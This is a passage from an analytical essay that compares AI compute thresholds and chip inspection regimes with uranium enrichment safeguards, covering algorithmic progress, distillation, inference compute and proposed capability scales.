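A large data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take the same training past 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The Iran negotiators wanted a year of warning, but no realistic cap on a large data centre would give governments even a week. The agreement therefore depends on inspectors monitoring what the chips are doing.

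Scher and colleagues consider shutting down the chips and the factories that make them, which could lengthen the time a breakout takes to a decade or more. They decide against it because it would deprive people of the benefits of running existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough. Their draft still allows the coalition to cap annual chip production so that no country can build up a large reserve and then withdraw.

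### Counting chips and checking their use

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

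Chip production is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. For example, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. However, chips are harder than uranium to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

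Finding chips that are already in use would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, roughly the time one cascade of IR-6 centrifuges would need to turn Iran's 60%-enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb.

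Inspectors at declared sites would need to tell training from inference. The draft lets them use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were running, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. If they could not rule out banned training, the chips would have to be switched off.

Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips in a data centre that was supposed to do only inference, because training with the methods of 2025 needs chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Enrichment is a partial precedent, because the way a plant connects its centrifuges affects what it can make efficiently.

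Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the chips' capacity, as they do with separative capacity at some enrichment plants. This check would be even weaker for AI. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of a year's work is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 12 times the draft's limit for a training run. An operator could easily blame a gap of that size on maintenance or slow software, so inspectors would still need to examine the work itself.

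### Chips with the same rating

Two centrifuges with the same separative capacity can do the same amount of enrichment, which is their only job. AI chips do a wider range of work, and two chips with the same FLOP/s can perform very differently.

Memory is one reason. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read it about 40% faster. Reading speed matters a lot for inference because a chip repeatedly reads a model's weights as it produces text. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market under earlier US limits, is a more extreme case. It does only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100 but reads its memory about 20% faster. It therefore counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, even though it may produce text at least as quickly when memory is the bottleneck.

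Rule-makers have responded by adding a second measure. The US rule on sales to China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Scher and colleagues apply their cluster rule to any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s would exceed this threshold, though together they compute only about as fast as two H100s.

Chip ratings also do not add up the way separative work does across an ideal cascade. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them waiting for one another, so their combined output depends on the network and the software as well as the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 6,400 chip-years on H100s at 50% utilisation and 10,700 at 30%.

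Precision also affects the count of work. TPP adjusts for bit length, but the EU and California thresholds count operations regardless of bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore do 10^26 operations in about half the chip time, or 4,000 chip-years at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its total by describing its operations as low-precision. Even under this rule, two runs with the same total can use very different amounts of hardware.

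## Why the same compute does not mean the same capability

Unlike separative work, a FLOP count measures the computation performed, not the result. It therefore indicates what a developer produced only if all developers use their compute equally well.

Developers can use the same compute and get different capabilities because their technologies differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that these differences can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Gaseous diffusion and the most efficient centrifuges differ by about the same factor in electricity used per SWU.

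Removing such differences from the measurement would require a value function for AI, a formula that converts a model's capability into the work required to produce it, whatever the method. Nobody has found one. The uranium formula relies on total uranium and U-235 both being conserved during enrichment. Capability is not conserved, since a developer can copy it with almost no work or lose it through bad training. Two kilograms of enriched uranium also take twice the separative work of one, whereas two copies of a model take no more training than one.

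### Algorithmic progress

Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the fall at 2–6 times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3–60 times. Over three years, the difference between these rates is enormous:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^26 FLOP shrinks to after three years | Chip-years on H100s at 40% utilisation |
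|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 300 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 8 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.04 (two weeks on one chip) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The range of 2–6, with a central estimate of 3, comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

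The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It measures "catch-up", which is how quickly the compute needed to match a certain score falls once one model has reached it. The data cover models from 2023 to 2025 and include gains from later stages of training. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is also more relevant to a regulator who wants to stop an existing capability from spreading.

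The 60 is a weighted average over several score levels, and the median is only 16. At individual levels, the yearly fall ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times, which suggests the method is very sensitive to a few models. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suspected two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were responsible. Removing them lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20 times (80% interval 2–200). Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses 10 times a year (80% interval 2–50). So "several times a year" is fairly safe, but a forecast of what 10^26 FLOP will be worth in three years could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

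One could correct the compute count for better methods. Researchers define "effective compute" as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over some older method. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient then counts as 10^26. If the gain were a single number, effective compute would come close to an SWU for AI.

The gain from better algorithms seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Ho notes that extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. The scientists who devised the SWU had a similar problem, since a machine's effect varies with the assay,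 but they knew exactly how it varied and could cancel out the variation.

Governments could instead keep lowering their thresholds. Barnett accepts that they would have to, and that this would mean monitoring smaller and smaller clusters. If the threshold fell tenfold each year, today's 10^26 FLOP would become 10^23 after three years, which 16 H100s could perform in six months. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would not require anyone to register a cluster of that size. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) also give reasons to raise a threshold. Models above it may turn out to be harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will cover developers with few resources to spend on compliance.

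The other option is to restrict the research itself, which Barnett thinks governments would need to do to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. This might be feasible while few people can advance the frontier, but states may not let inspectors into classified programmes, and limits on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Enrichment has a milder version of this problem, because better centrifuges shorten breakout time but don't change the separative work needed for a bomb.

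### Copying, fine-tuning and distillation

Iran's 60% enriched uranium stores a great deal of past work, but Iran could use it only once. Model weights also store past work, but their owner can use them indefinitely and give away copies. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on a cluster of only a few. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, other states might have no way to verify that no copies remained. Inspectors can look for missing uranium by weighing what is left, but a similar check wouldn't reveal a stolen copy of a model, because the original would still be there.

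Developers can also build on a model without repeating its original training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, rules typically count only the compute used to train the student. A related method trains a model on text that another model has written. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, since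 revoked, did not.

The SWU formula deals with reuse by subtracting the value of the feed. The plant uses up the feed, so nobody can claim the same work twice. A similar rule for AI would add the teacher's compute to the student's. But if a thousand developers distilled one model trained with 10^26 FLOP, each would report at least 10^26 FLOP, and the total would count the teacher's training a thousand times. If they left out the teacher's compute, every student would appear to have needed little compute.

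Limits on training still have some effect on distillation, because someone has to train the teacher model first. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper for developers to reproduce but does not give them access to higher ones. A cap on the largest training runs would therefore also limit the capabilities available to copy, though it would not affect models whose weights are already public.

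### Reasoning and compute spent in use

Uranium at 90% stays at 90% however long its owner keeps it. A model's performance can improve if it runs for longer.

Two OpenAI models from 2024 probably took similar amounts of compute to train but scored very differently on tests. Epoch AI and its co-authors compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believed OpenAI had built from GPT-4o by training it to reason through problems in steps. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. However, o1-high also used more compute on each answer, so the comparison does not separate the effects of training and inference.

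McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, isolated inference by giving the same models larger budgets of tokens. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. These are the average gains on four of its tests:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
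|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the models learned whether each answer was right and could try again if it was wrong. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. Still, the newer models usually did better with large budgets, so a test with a small budget may understate their capability most. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute instead of as a single score.

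A training threshold doesn't account for any of this. For the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, using 64,000 tokens on a question takes about 10^16 FLOP and using 5 million takes about 10^18, but its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP either way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The thresholds also leave out tools such as web search and coding software, which can make a model more capable without further training.

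As a result, training compute has become a weaker guide to progress. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

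The cost of inference limits its use. Developers spread the cost of training over every later query, but *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that they pay for inference each time. Barnett suggests that if a dangerous capability needed a great deal of inference, it might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors were already monitoring. A cap on chips would therefore restrict inference as well as training, unlike a cap on training FLOP.

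### No significant quantity for AI

Even a regulator who could measure capability exactly would need to know how much was too much. The IAEA's significant quantity is approximate, but even the lowest estimate given earlier of the material needed for a bomb is within a factor of six of it. For AI, the limits written so far range from 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty to 10^26 in California. They serve different purposes, but none is set at a point where AI is known to become dangerous.

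Some critics doubt that such a point exists. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon transforms the state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and electricity did. They add that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and Horowitz and Kahn expect other countries to catch up with today's few manufacturers. They prefer standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

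Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object that nothing in an AI system marks it as peaceful or harmful. The same model might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. They contrast this with a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. That line is less sharp than they suggest, since the same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, but an inspector can still measure the assay of a sample and compare it with an agreed limit.

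The two articles differ on chips. Klyman and Piliero think compute is the one part of AI that governments can control, but that misuse will be almost impossible to prevent once a model exists.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would create the kind of dividing line AI now lacks, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Barnett takes the possibility more seriously and argues that governments should act early because they may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI. That is a good reason to set a low limit, but regulators can't use it to calculate what the limit should be.

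### A common scale for capability

The nearest thing to a value function for AI may be the scale in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once places every model on one scale, including models that were never given the same test. GPT-4o is at 1.77 on this scale, and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

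They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. With b fixed, the extra compute needed to raise capability by ΔC is a factor of e^(ΔC/k). This looks like the formula a regulator would want, but k is poorly known. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of Llama models, with an average of 0.168. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is 0.88, so with unchanged methods it would take about 190 times as much compute at the average k, but anywhere from 80 to 1,500 times across the range. Meanwhile b rises by about 0.3 a year, which is how Ho and colleagues arrive at algorithmic progress of roughly 6 times a year.

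The scale's zero and unit are also arbitrary, and the researchers set both using one test, WinoGrande. The two free constants in the uranium value function, by contrast, do not affect the calculated amount of separative work.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test involving images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care about coding ability.

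The choice of scale can determine who appears to be ahead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers usually choose a test because it ranks models correctly, without requiring its units to mean anything. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many errors. The paper shows that developers with small fixed budgets eventually catch up with those whose spending keeps growing if accuracy is what matters, but never do if each tenfold cut in errors is equally valuable. The SWU also depends on a convention, but everyone who enriches uranium uses the same one.

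### Compute as a first filter

Compute can help decide which models to examine even if it is a poor measure of capability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well compute predicts the best scores developers can attain. Using thousands of models with public weights, they drew a curve for each of six tests so that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute scored below it. They then checked each curve against models from the next period, usually about three months later. On four tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%, but in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the earlier limit.

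Predicting an upper limit is right for a threshold, since a regulator wants to know what a model might be able to do. But the result is less impressive than it sounds, because the share below a curve can exceed 98% by at most two points, and a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average across the six tests, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Three months is also a short time for a law to stay accurate.

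Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds but don't claim that they measure danger. A developer can estimate training compute before starting, the calculation takes little effort, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies. They would use thresholds to decide who must notify the government and test their models, then use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. They accept that capability and effective compute track risk better, but both are harder to measure, and nobody can test a model before it exists.

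Their advice to count only pretraining, which they gave partly because later stages used so little compute, is now outdated. By 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Their broader argument requires only that the most capable models keep using the most compute, and the evidence still favours this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute, and finds that better methods matter most for making smaller, cheaper models. For modest levels of capability, better methods reduced the compute required by a factor of up to 8,000.
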